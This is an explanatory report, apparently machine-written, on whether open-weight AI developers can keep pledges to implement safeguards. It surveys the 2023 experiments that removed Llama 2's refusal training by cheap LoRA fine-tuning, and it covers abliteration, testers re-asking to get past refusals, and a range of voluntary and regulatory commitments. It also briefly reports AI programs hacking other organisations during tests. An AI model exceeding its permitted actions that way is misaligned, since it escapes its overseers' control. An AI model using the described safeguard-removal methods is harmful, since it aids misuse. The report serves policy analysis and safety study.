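# Removable refusal training and tamper-resistant safeguards: can developers of open-weight AI models keep a pledge to implement safeguards?

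## Open-weight models, refusal training and safety pledges

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Some developers of these models have made safety pledges, which are public and mostly voluntary commitments to implement safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep people from using a model for serious harm. The most familiar one is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Its effects lie in the weights, so anyone who can change the weights can undo it. Whether a developer can publish a model and still keep such a pledge therefore depends a good deal on how models acquire their behaviour and how easily they lose it.

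### Weights and training

Today's language models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and the largest open-weight models now have more than a trillion. A training algorithm sets the weights by running examples through the network, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights a little to reduce them, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. To use the model, a person needs only the finished weights and a fairly small amount of code to run them.

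Training starts with pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks by an international group of experts, a model learns from billions or trillions of examples at this stage. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model with broad knowledge, including knowledge from any dangerous material the developer left in the training data.

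Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use, at much lower cost. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of the answers it should give. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own answers, and the algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Refusal training uses both techniques. The developer can pair harmful requests with polite refusals, or reward the model for refusing them.

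Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves most of what it learned in pretraining intact, so a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain that information. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues distinguish safeguards that rely on refusal from those that rely on ignorance, where the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, in *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for how well safeguards hold up.

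### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, or a legal publisher on contracts. Training on examples of compliance with harmful requests shifts the weights towards compliance just as readily, and is called harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, even when the dataset is ordinary and contains nothing harmful, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, one of the leading publishers of open-weight models, produced the framework jointly.

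Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a great deal of computer memory for a large model. Most people who adapt models on a budget use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. The weights of a model sit in large rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ fixed and adds a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

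W = W₀ + BA

Only B and A change during training. A matrix of 8,192 rows by 8,192 columns holds about 67 million numbers. For a matrix of this size, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 has a B with 8,192 rows and 8 columns, and an A with 8 rows and 8,192 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so the fine-tuner trains about 131,000, or 0.2 per cent of the original number. Multiplying B and A gives a full 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, so the correction can apply to every number in W₀. The low rank restricts the variety of the correction, because each of its rows is a mixture of the same eight rows of A.

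Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs only changes of this restricted kind, and their experiments supported this. On GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 wide, a rank of one or two was enough for tasks they tried. LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. In one configuration, it also cut the size of the file that stored the result from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user can keep that file separate and load it alongside the original model, or add BA to W₀ once to get an altered model that runs exactly as fast as the original.

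LoRA mostly saves memory and storage. *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open-weight AI, cites 2025 research in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning with about 67 per cent of the computation. That saving is far smaller than the 500-fold reduction in trained numbers. The machine must also hold the entire frozen model while it trains the adapter. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect the danger of deliberate modification to come mainly from well-resourced actors in the case of the very largest models.

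By their own analysis, this is limited comfort, because a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for people without that skill to download. The number of people able to carry out the fine-tuning therefore matters less than whether any of them is willing to share the resulting model.

Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal activations that weakens its safeguards. Fine-tuning is the best-known form. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a request, and someone running the model can alter them without changing the weights. Hossain and colleagues found at least one effective form of tampering for each of the 21 open-weight models they tested.

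### Hosted and published models

Most of the strongest models are closed. Their developers keep the weights on their own computers, and users send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API). This lets developers add safeguards around the model. They can filter requests and answers, monitor accounts for patterns of abuse, and ban abusive users. When somebody finds a new way to get past the model's refusals, the developer can fix the weakness for every user at once. As a last resort, the developer can withdraw the model.

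*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, filtering and bans all require control over access. Developers permanently lose that control when they release a model's weights, so they can't apply these safeguards to downloaded copies. Refusal training stays with the model, but AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, describes it as often easily reversible for anyone who has the weights. In AISI's own tests, one recent open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times, without changing the weights.

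The developer of an open-weight model can still publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone adopt it, and a person who wants the flaw will keep the old one. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down. Removal deters casual misusers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but does not affect copies that others have stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer may also run its own hosted service with filters and monitoring, but these protect only against misuse by people who choose that service. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, adds that the risks spread across borders once the weights are released, so managing them is a shared international interest.

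Tse and colleagues call safety training the only mitigation that continues to apply after release, a notable concession from a group that includes staff of an organisation that releases open-weight models. The claim is slightly too strong, since in the same framework they rate removing hazardous material from the training data as one of the most durable defences available, and its effects also persist in the published weights. Still, any protection a downloaded copy has must already be in the weights at release, and it must survive whatever the new owner does to them.

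Cleverly worded requests can also get past the refusal training of hosted models, and some developers sell fine-tuning of their hosted models, which can override refusals. But a host that discovers such abuse can close the account and learn from what the user did, while a developer that releases a model's weights will usually never know about the abuse.

Any judgement of a release has to weigh these losses against the benefits of openness. Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines, so they don't have to send sensitive data to a supplier, and no supplier can change or discontinue the model they rely on. Researchers can examine its internals, which some safety work requires. People with little money can adapt it to languages and trades that large companies neglect. Several of these benefits depend on the freedom to alter the weights, which also makes refusals removable, so a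 safeguard that blocked all fine-tuning would defeat much of the purpose of publishing the weights.

### Who publishes weights, and how far they trail

Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, named the main developers of open models in an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, *Open Language Models*. They include Meta in the United States and four Chinese companies: Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu, now called Z.ai (GLM). The chip maker NVIDIA and the non-profit institute Ai2 also publish models, along with much or all of the data behind them. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. All four of the 2026 releases in Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models came from two of the Chinese companies, Zhipu and Moonshot.

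People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Strictly, open-source AI comes with the training data and code, or at least a full account of them. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) supplied the information about data that the standard definition requires. The difference hardly matters for removing safeguards, because that requires only the weights.

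Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a broad index of capability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, while the best closed model scored 368. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

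A figure of this kind depends on the date it is calculated. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day every day since. An average over several releases is steadier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own general index. Both measures exclude unreleased models, so open-weight models may be further behind the most advanced private systems than these figures suggest.

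The gap looks somewhat wider in cybersecurity, where misuse is a pressing worry. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind that estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The leading open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on an index of hacking-related skills, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

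Using its own tests and an earlier GLM model, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' full ability, so it probably overestimated the gap. The two sets of tests differ too much to show whether the gap has widened again since.

The delay is short on either estimate. GPT-5.5 was one of two closed models whose jump in hacking ability in April 2026 prompted international warnings. By October, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, scored within two points of it on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI can still filter requests to GPT-5.5 and ban users who abuse it, but no one can do this with downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. AISI treats the delay as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before similar abilities spread without the same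 safeguards.

### The problem for a pledge

A developer that trains an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests can truthfully report on the day of release that it has implemented a safeguard. Soon afterwards, people may be circulating copies without the safeguard, and the developer cannot recall them. A hosted model's refusals can fail too, but its developer has other measures to fall back on and can promise to keep working on the model's safeguards.

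Researchers have tried to make safeguards that last. Some train models for tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives tampering while the model stays useful. Others work on unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose chosen knowledge or abilities, so that an attacker who removes the refusals has less to recover. If refusals are easy to remove, is a pledge to implement safeguards empty when the developer of an open-weight model makes it? Could tamper-resistant training or unlearning allow the developer to keep that pledge?

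## What a pledge to implement safeguards asks of a developer

Whether such a pledge is empty depends on what the developer promised. "We will implement safeguards" could mean that a company will train some refusals into its model or that it will keep people from building weapons with the model's help, and few companies make clear which they mean. Any competent team can train a model to refuse some requests, but preventing people from using it to build weapons may be beyond all of them.

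### Four readings

Suppose a company pledges to implement safeguards against the use of its models for biological weapons. It trains its next model to refuse requests about such weapons and publishes the weights. A week later, a stranger uploads an altered copy that answers those requests. Has the company kept its pledge?

The company has kept its pledge if the pledge required only that some safeguard exist. On this *presence reading*, its refusal training is enough, regardless of how well the refusals work.

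A *release-day reading* is stricter because it requires the safeguard to work on the model as released. A tester would give the unaltered model harmful requests, some of them disguised, and count how often it complied. Good refusal training can pass this test, but DeepSeek V4-Pro would probably fail it, since it complied when AISI's testers repeated a request.

A *durability reading* of the pledge also requires the safeguard to withstand the modifications that the company could foresee. These include fine-tuning, since a main reason to publish a model's weights is to let others adapt it. Refusal training does not meet this requirement, because a modest amount of fine-tuning removes it.

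A promise that a model's safeguards will withstand attack, however, makes sense only if it states an attack budget, meaning the computation, data, skill and time that an attacker can use, and only if the model stays useful to everyone else. Child-resistant medicine packaging is judged in a similar way, and is not expected to stop an adult with pliers. American regulators test it by giving it to young children for ten minutes. At least 80 per cent of the children must fail to open it, and most older adults must succeed.

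On the *risk reading*, the developer must keep the risk of serious harm below a stated level, and safeguards are one of several ways to do so. Because the developer has to assume that somebody will remove the model's refusals, the risk depends on how dangerous the model is without them. A model able to guide a novice through the difficult steps would fail however well it had been trained to refuse. A small model could pass without any refusals if it contained no more virology than a school textbook.

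When the wording of a pledge doesn't settle whether it covers altered copies of a model, there is some reason to read it narrowly. Pledges are voluntary, and a company that wanted to guarantee how altered copies behave could have said so. Manufacturers also aren't usually responsible for everything that strangers do to their products.

For serious misuse, however, the durability and risk readings fit the pledge's purpose better. People who hear of safeguards against weapons will assume that the safeguards hinder those who want weapons, but those are the people with the most reason to remove them. Refusals in a published model may still deter casual users who never look for an altered copy. That is useful, but much less than most people would take the pledge to mean.

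### Two ways to be empty

People who call a pledge empty may mean that a developer can keep it without doing anything that matters, or that no developer could keep it. The two complaints cannot both be true of the same pledge on the same reading.

Under the presence reading, a pledge changes nothing, because almost every large developer already trains its models to refuse something. Meeting the pledge under the release-day reading takes real work, and a careless company can fail. For an open-weight model, however, much of the benefit may last only until somebody publishes an altered copy, so the pledge still changes little.

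On the durability reading, the pledge may be impossible to keep. No known safeguard qualifies if "foreseeable modification" includes anything a well-equipped laboratory might do given months. If it includes only attacks made with less time and fewer resources, whether any safeguard qualifies is less clear and depends on how well tamper-resistant training and data filtering work.

The risk reading can make the pledge too easy or too hard to keep. A developer that chooses its own threshold can set it so high that every release passes, while a strict threshold might rule out any open release of a very capable model.

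Even then, the developer can keep its promise by not publishing the weights, so the promise is impossible to meet only with this release. This matters because a company may argue that nobody can blame it for failing to do the impossible. That argument works for a promise to make published refusals permanent, but not for a promise to keep risk below a threshold, because the company chose to publish.

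### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Amazon, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple joined in 2024. The original text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, commits the companies to test their models, share information about risks, protect their weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish reports on what their models can do. The other three commitments cover labelling AI-made images and sound, researching societal risks, and using AI on large problems such as climate change.

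The eight commitments are mostly duties to investigate and report. The companies promised to do research on "increasing the robustness of AI systems against misuse" and to exchange information about attempts to get round safeguards. None of the eight is a promise that a released model will have safeguards against misuse, so strictly speaking they don't meet even the presence reading.

The commitment on weights covers only "proprietary and unreleased model weights", and its stated aim is to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". A company that chooses to publish its weights has sanctioned their release, so its duty to guard them ends just when outsiders become able to alter them.

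It is also unclear which open-weight models the July 2023 commitments cover. Where the commitments referred to particular models, they applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means at the time of each release, an open-weight model that trails the best closed models by a few months is never in scope. If it means in July 2023, when GPT-4 was among the strongest models, all of today's leading open-weight models are in scope. The scope clause gives GPT-4 and several of its contemporaries as examples, which favours the July 2023 reading but does not quite settle the question.

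For the September signatories, the White House replaced this test. Its *Voluntary AI Commitments* apply to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Under this wording, each new best model from Nvidia counts, even if it is far less powerful than OpenAI's. Neither document makes clear whether the change also applied to the July signatories, so it remains debatable whether the commitments cover Meta's models. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

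The administration created no mechanism for monitoring compliance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to assess it from the companies' own publications. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the text, and looked for evidence from all 16 companies up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point if its publications showed that it had done what the indicator described.

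The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. Companies did especially poorly on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero on it, including Nvidia and Meta, although Meta scored at least 60 per cent overall.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public documentation. The company may still have good security that it prefers not to describe. The companies had promised to publish information only in the commitment on public reporting. Meta did not lose points for releasing its weights, since the three indicators concern cybersecurity, insider threats and staff access. But the zeros do show that, more than a year after most of the companies signed, an outsider could not tell whether they had kept this promise. Wang and colleagues warn that a statement of adherence can create the illusion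 of significant action.

None of the 30 indicators measures whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning, because the commitments do not require it. A company could have scored 100 per cent while publishing a model whose refusals anyone could remove. Better checking would have exposed broken promises, but it would not have required companies to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

### Thresholds and fine-tuning attacks

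The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, come much closer to the risk reading. Each company agreed to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it would keep risks within those thresholds. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. The companies' risk assessments should also consider how well their mitigations work against foreseeable use and misuse.

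These promises are demanding for a developer that releases model weights openly. Harmful fine-tuning is foreseeable misuse, and a mitigation that fine-tuning can remove is not very effective. A company that takes the wording seriously therefore has to assess an open release as if the model's refusal training had already been removed. It may publish the model only if the remaining risk is below its threshold.

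The weak point is that each company sets its own thresholds, and a lax threshold would make a serious commitment trivial again. A company can consult governments and outside experts, but no authority approves its thresholds, and the only penalty for breaking the promise is bad publicity. Like the American text, the Seoul text calls for securing only *unreleased* weights.

Among the major texts, only the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, addresses fine-tuning attacks in one of its duties. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

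The chapter's measure on safety mitigations requires a signatory's mitigations to be appropriate, which includes being sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure such as fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking. The signatory must also take the model's release and distribution strategy into account. The permitted mitigations include refusal training, data filtering, filters on requests and answers, and staged access.

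The more natural reading of the reference to release strategy is that publishing the weights raises the standard. Anyone can try fine-tuning attacks on a published model, whereas a developer that hosts its model and doesn't offer fine-tuning has little to fear from them unless someone steals the weights. Safeguards that are robust enough for the hosted model may therefore be inadequate for the published one. An open-weight developer might instead argue that the reference allows it some leniency, since it can't filter what people do with downloaded copies.

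Another part of the chapter supports this view by allowing a signatory to put a model on the market only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Leniency about mitigations would not reduce those risks. The Code thus combines the durability reading with the risk reading. However, it does not define "sufficiently", so a developer and a regulator could accept the same wording but disagree about a particular release.

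The Code also differs from the other texts in its legal position. Signing is voluntary, but signatories use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A company that does not sign must show compliance in some other way if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU. The Act exempts open-source models from some of its duties, unless they carry systemic risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

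### A promise to follow a process

A developer of open-weight models might accept most of this criticism but still object to the word "empty". It could argue that no company can promise that strangers won't tamper with its models' refusals, but any company can promise to test its models, employ people to look for danger and let outsiders inspect the work. Such a promise binds open-weight developers as firmly as any others, and outsiders can detect a breach.

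The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is a good test case for this question. President Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, shaped the pledge, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that he circulated a draft before the meeting and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Meta and Nvidia, which both publish model weights, therefore contributed to the pledge.

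New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that the document has fewer than 400 words and four points. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the points. A signatory must have "robust internal controls" that track what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also have an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent committee of its board to oversee everyone involved.

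During training, these duties apply in full to an open releaser. A company that publishes weights can still measure what its model can do in biology and show the results to an auditor. This duty is arguably more valuable for an open model than for a hosted one, because the developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

"Deployment" is harder to interpret. It may include the use of downloaded copies, in which case the company has promised to monitor something it usually cannot see. If it covers only the company's own services, the promise leaves out a large part of how people use an open-weight model.

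The companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives almost the same wording and connects the meeting with recent incidents, including an AI-driven breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all admitted that their programs hacked other organisations during tests that were meant to be controlled. Given these incidents, the clause seems to concern models that exceed their instructions. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to break into a hospital's computers, the model is doing what he intends, but not what the company intended. The clause could also be read as a promise to prevent such misuse, because it doesn't specify whose intentions count.

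The internal team must ensure that "any issues are remediated", but the developer of an open-weight model cannot do this for copies that people have already downloaded. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so the standard is what the company intended. If the company intended its model to refuse harmful requests on the day of release, and the model did so, the controls operated as intended.

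Suppose a developer of open-weight models complies with all four points. Its team and auditor find that its new model refuses every request about chemical weapons but gives expert help with them once someone removes the refusals. The board committee receives a report. Must the developer now keep the weights private?

The best argument that a company must act on this finding is that it is an "issue" and can only be remedied effectively before publication. But the text sets no threshold above which a company must hold a model back, and it doesn't require companies to test a model with its refusals removed, so a company could comply without ever discovering the problem.

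The objection is therefore partly right. A process pledge sets requirements that a company can fail to meet, such as having an auditor. It can also make people learn useful things they would rather not know. But an open-weight developer can faithfully follow the four points as written and still publish a dangerous model.

Much may depend on details the companies must now supply. In early December the administration and the six signatories agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

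A developer that releases open weights could use those internal standards to give the commitment some force. Meta or Nvidia could define a safeguard as inadequate if cheap fine-tuning removes it, or could require a test of the fine-tuned model before releasing any weights. Either company could also adopt standards that cover only the model as released and still meet the deadline.

Enforcement remains weak. Trump described the deal as "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism to enforce it. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the new deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, would happen if developers missed them. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted by New Vision, asks who would punish a company for non-compliance. He also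 thinks companies can't simply ignore such codes, particularly while calls for regulation are growing. The document leaves open whether its steps could become law.

### Where open weights drop out of view

A separate American arrangement appears to exclude open-weight models. In August 2026 leading AI companies, including Meta and Nvidia, met officials at the White House and agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the government review advanced models before release. A developer may submit a model for a review of up to 30 days. The administration decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders know about it only from people familiar with the discussions.

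Nolan (2026) writes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework reportedly covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, and that open-weight models appear to fall outside it. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

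If the reports are right, the framework leaves out open-weight models, for which a review before release is most useful because the developer cannot withdraw them afterwards. The reason may be practical, since the open-weight models that most worry US officials come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to submit them, but that would not explain leaving out American models.

A group of governments and AI companies addressed the subject more directly in Paris on 9 November 2026. Their *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) refers to "the removal or circumvention of safeguards, including abliteration". Abliteration disables a model's refusals by suppressing the internal signal that triggers them, without further training. Mistral and OpenAI, which publish open-weight models, signed the declaration, as did Hugging Face, the main host of such models.

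In the declaration, developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting down model operations "within their control", which excludes copies on other people's machines. But they only "acknowledge" the risk that safeguards will be removed and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development.

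The declaration still gives developers of open-weight models one firm duty. Signatories promised to disclose known limitations, so if a model's refusals are easy to remove, its developer should say so. Any developer can do this, even one that can't promise permanent refusals. Disclosure would also give hospitals, regulators and other users a more accurate picture of the model. However, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The signatories also set no shared limits on risk.

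The Dumfries House Principles are far more general. The Ditchley Foundation published them on 4 December 2026, after a summit that King Charles III convened in Scotland. Two of the ten headings in Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) are that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design" and that prudence at the frontier is common sense.

"Safe by design" is somewhat relevant to open weights, because only safeguards within the model are included when someone downloads it. But the phrase fits all four readings. A developer could use it to describe ordinary refusal training, and a critic could reply that a design is hardly safe if anyone can undo it with a little fine-tuning. The principles give a person assessing a particular release very little to measure. The announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation,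 2026), says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles as values and limits against which companies and governments can judge their choices.

### Which open releasers signed

The table covers some of the main companies that publish weights. For the Dumfries House Principles, it records participation because the Ditchley Foundation names companies whose people helped develop the text but does not list signatories. LaCasse, citing the BBC, however, describes several of them as signatories, including Nvidia and OpenAI.

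| Text | Meta | Mistral | Nvidia | OpenAI | Amazon | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Signed | No | Signed | Signed | Signed | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Signed | Signed | Joined later | Signed | Signed | Zhipu only |
| EU Code, safety chapter (list of August 2025) | Declined | Signed | No | Signed | Signed | None |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Signed | No | Signed | Signed | No | None |
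| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | No | Signed | No | Signed | No | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Not named | Not named | Took part | Took part | Took part | None named |

A company that did not sign the Joint Commitment did not necessarily refuse to. The agreement was between the American president and American companies, so it would be odd to fault Mistral, a French company, for not signing. Amazon is a different case because its founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text.

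In July 2025 Meta announced that it would not sign the EU Code, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Meta rejected the one text with a duty that addresses fine-tuning attacks, and its chief executive later helped write another that has no such duty. The company may have had other reasons for refusing, since many of the Code's provisions have nothing to do with open weights. Its Seoul promise to keep severe risks within thresholds still stands, and on a fair reading that promise covers what people can do with an altered model.

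In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed AI safety commitments under China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for risks, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety practices. These are again largely promises about process and have the same limits as the Joint Commitment, since a company can test a model thoroughly and then publish it with refusals that others can remove.

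Zhipu has gone furthest of the four, since it also signed in Seoul and, under its newer name Z.ai, produced a risk framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI. An assessor of GLM-5.3 can therefore ask whether Zhipu set a threshold and whether the model stays within it after tampering. The assessor can't ask the same about Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026, on the basis of the texts in the table, because its developer, Moonshot, is not named as a party to any of them.

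## How cheaply refusal training is removed

Whether refusal training could satisfy the durability reading of a pledge depends on how much work it takes to remove. Several teams measured this in 2023 on Llama 2-Chat, a family of open-weight chat models that Meta had released that July with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. The models are now obsolete, but they were a fair test because Meta had worked hard on their safety. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta hired more than 350 people for the first of three stages of safety training alone. Human raters applying Meta's own standards then found fewer violations in the models' answers than in ChatGPT's.

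### The Llama 2 experiments

Gade and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight model on examples of compliance with harmful requests. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes doing the same to the largest model, using LoRA and a single GPU, the type of chip used to train most AI models. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) covers the smallest model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI's customers could fine-tune through its API. The sizes of the two larger datasets in the table come from *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), a later paper in the same series as the Gade and Lermen papers.

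| Experiment | Model | Training examples | Cost | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | About 5,000 | Under 200 dollars | Refused 95 per cent | Refused 0.6 per cent |
| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | About 18,000 | Under 200 dollars | Refused 99 per cent | Refused 2 per cent |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 7B | 100 | – | 0.3 per cent harmful answers | 80 per cent harmful answers |
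| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under 0.20 dollars | 1.8 per cent harmful answers | 89 per cent harmful answers |

The rows use different tests, so they don't show which model was easiest to alter. The figures for the 13-billion-weight model come from software that searched its answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot", so nonsense counted as compliance. Gade and colleagues therefore wrote a second test of 783 harmful requests and hired three people to judge the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The altered model complied with 99.5 per cent of the requests in most categories, and a human rater scored its help as between moderate and high.

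Lermen and colleagues used the same 783 requests. The original 70-billion-weight model refused 744 of them, and the altered model refused five. The altered model also kept its general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, went from 62 to 63 per cent, and on a test of common sense from 82 to 83.

Qi and colleagues counted harmful answers instead of refusals. They wrote 330 requests that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and counted only those graded 5. Fine-tuning on just ten examples raised the Llama model's rate of harmful answers to 50 per cent. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the fine-tuning must have weakened refusal in general and not just taught the model a few forbidden answers.

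### Damage from harmless data

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of everyday instructions and answers. They trained on each dataset once, using Meta's recommended settings for the Llama model. With Alpaca, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama 2-Chat. With Dolly, it rose somewhat less for both models.

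They suggest two possible causes. New training may overwrite part of the safety training, or teaching a model to be more helpful may work against its refusals. Some kinds of request, including those about malware and fraud, consistently got past the weakened refusals more often than others. Adding several hundred examples of refusals to Alpaca brought the figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo down to about 20 per cent, still nearly four times its starting point.

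Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data still makes newer models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability.

This is a problem for a pledge that covers foreseeable modifications. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could end up with a less safe model than the one it downloaded, even though nobody meant any harm. Meta could not have called such use unforeseeable, because its guide to Llama 2 recommended fine-tuning the models for particular products. A developer can at least warn users about the problem and give them refusal examples to mix into their own data.

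### Two hundred dollars against 2.6 million

Chip time is the easiest part of the cost to compare. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, Meta's own account of the models, give 1,720,320 GPU-hours for pretraining the 70-billion-weight version. Gade and colleagues assume a price of 1.50 dollars per GPU-hour, which gives:

1,720,320 GPU-hours × 1.50 dollars = 2,580,480 dollars

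2,580,480 dollars ÷ 200 dollars ≈ 12,900

At that price, pretraining cost about 12,900 times as much as removing the refusals.

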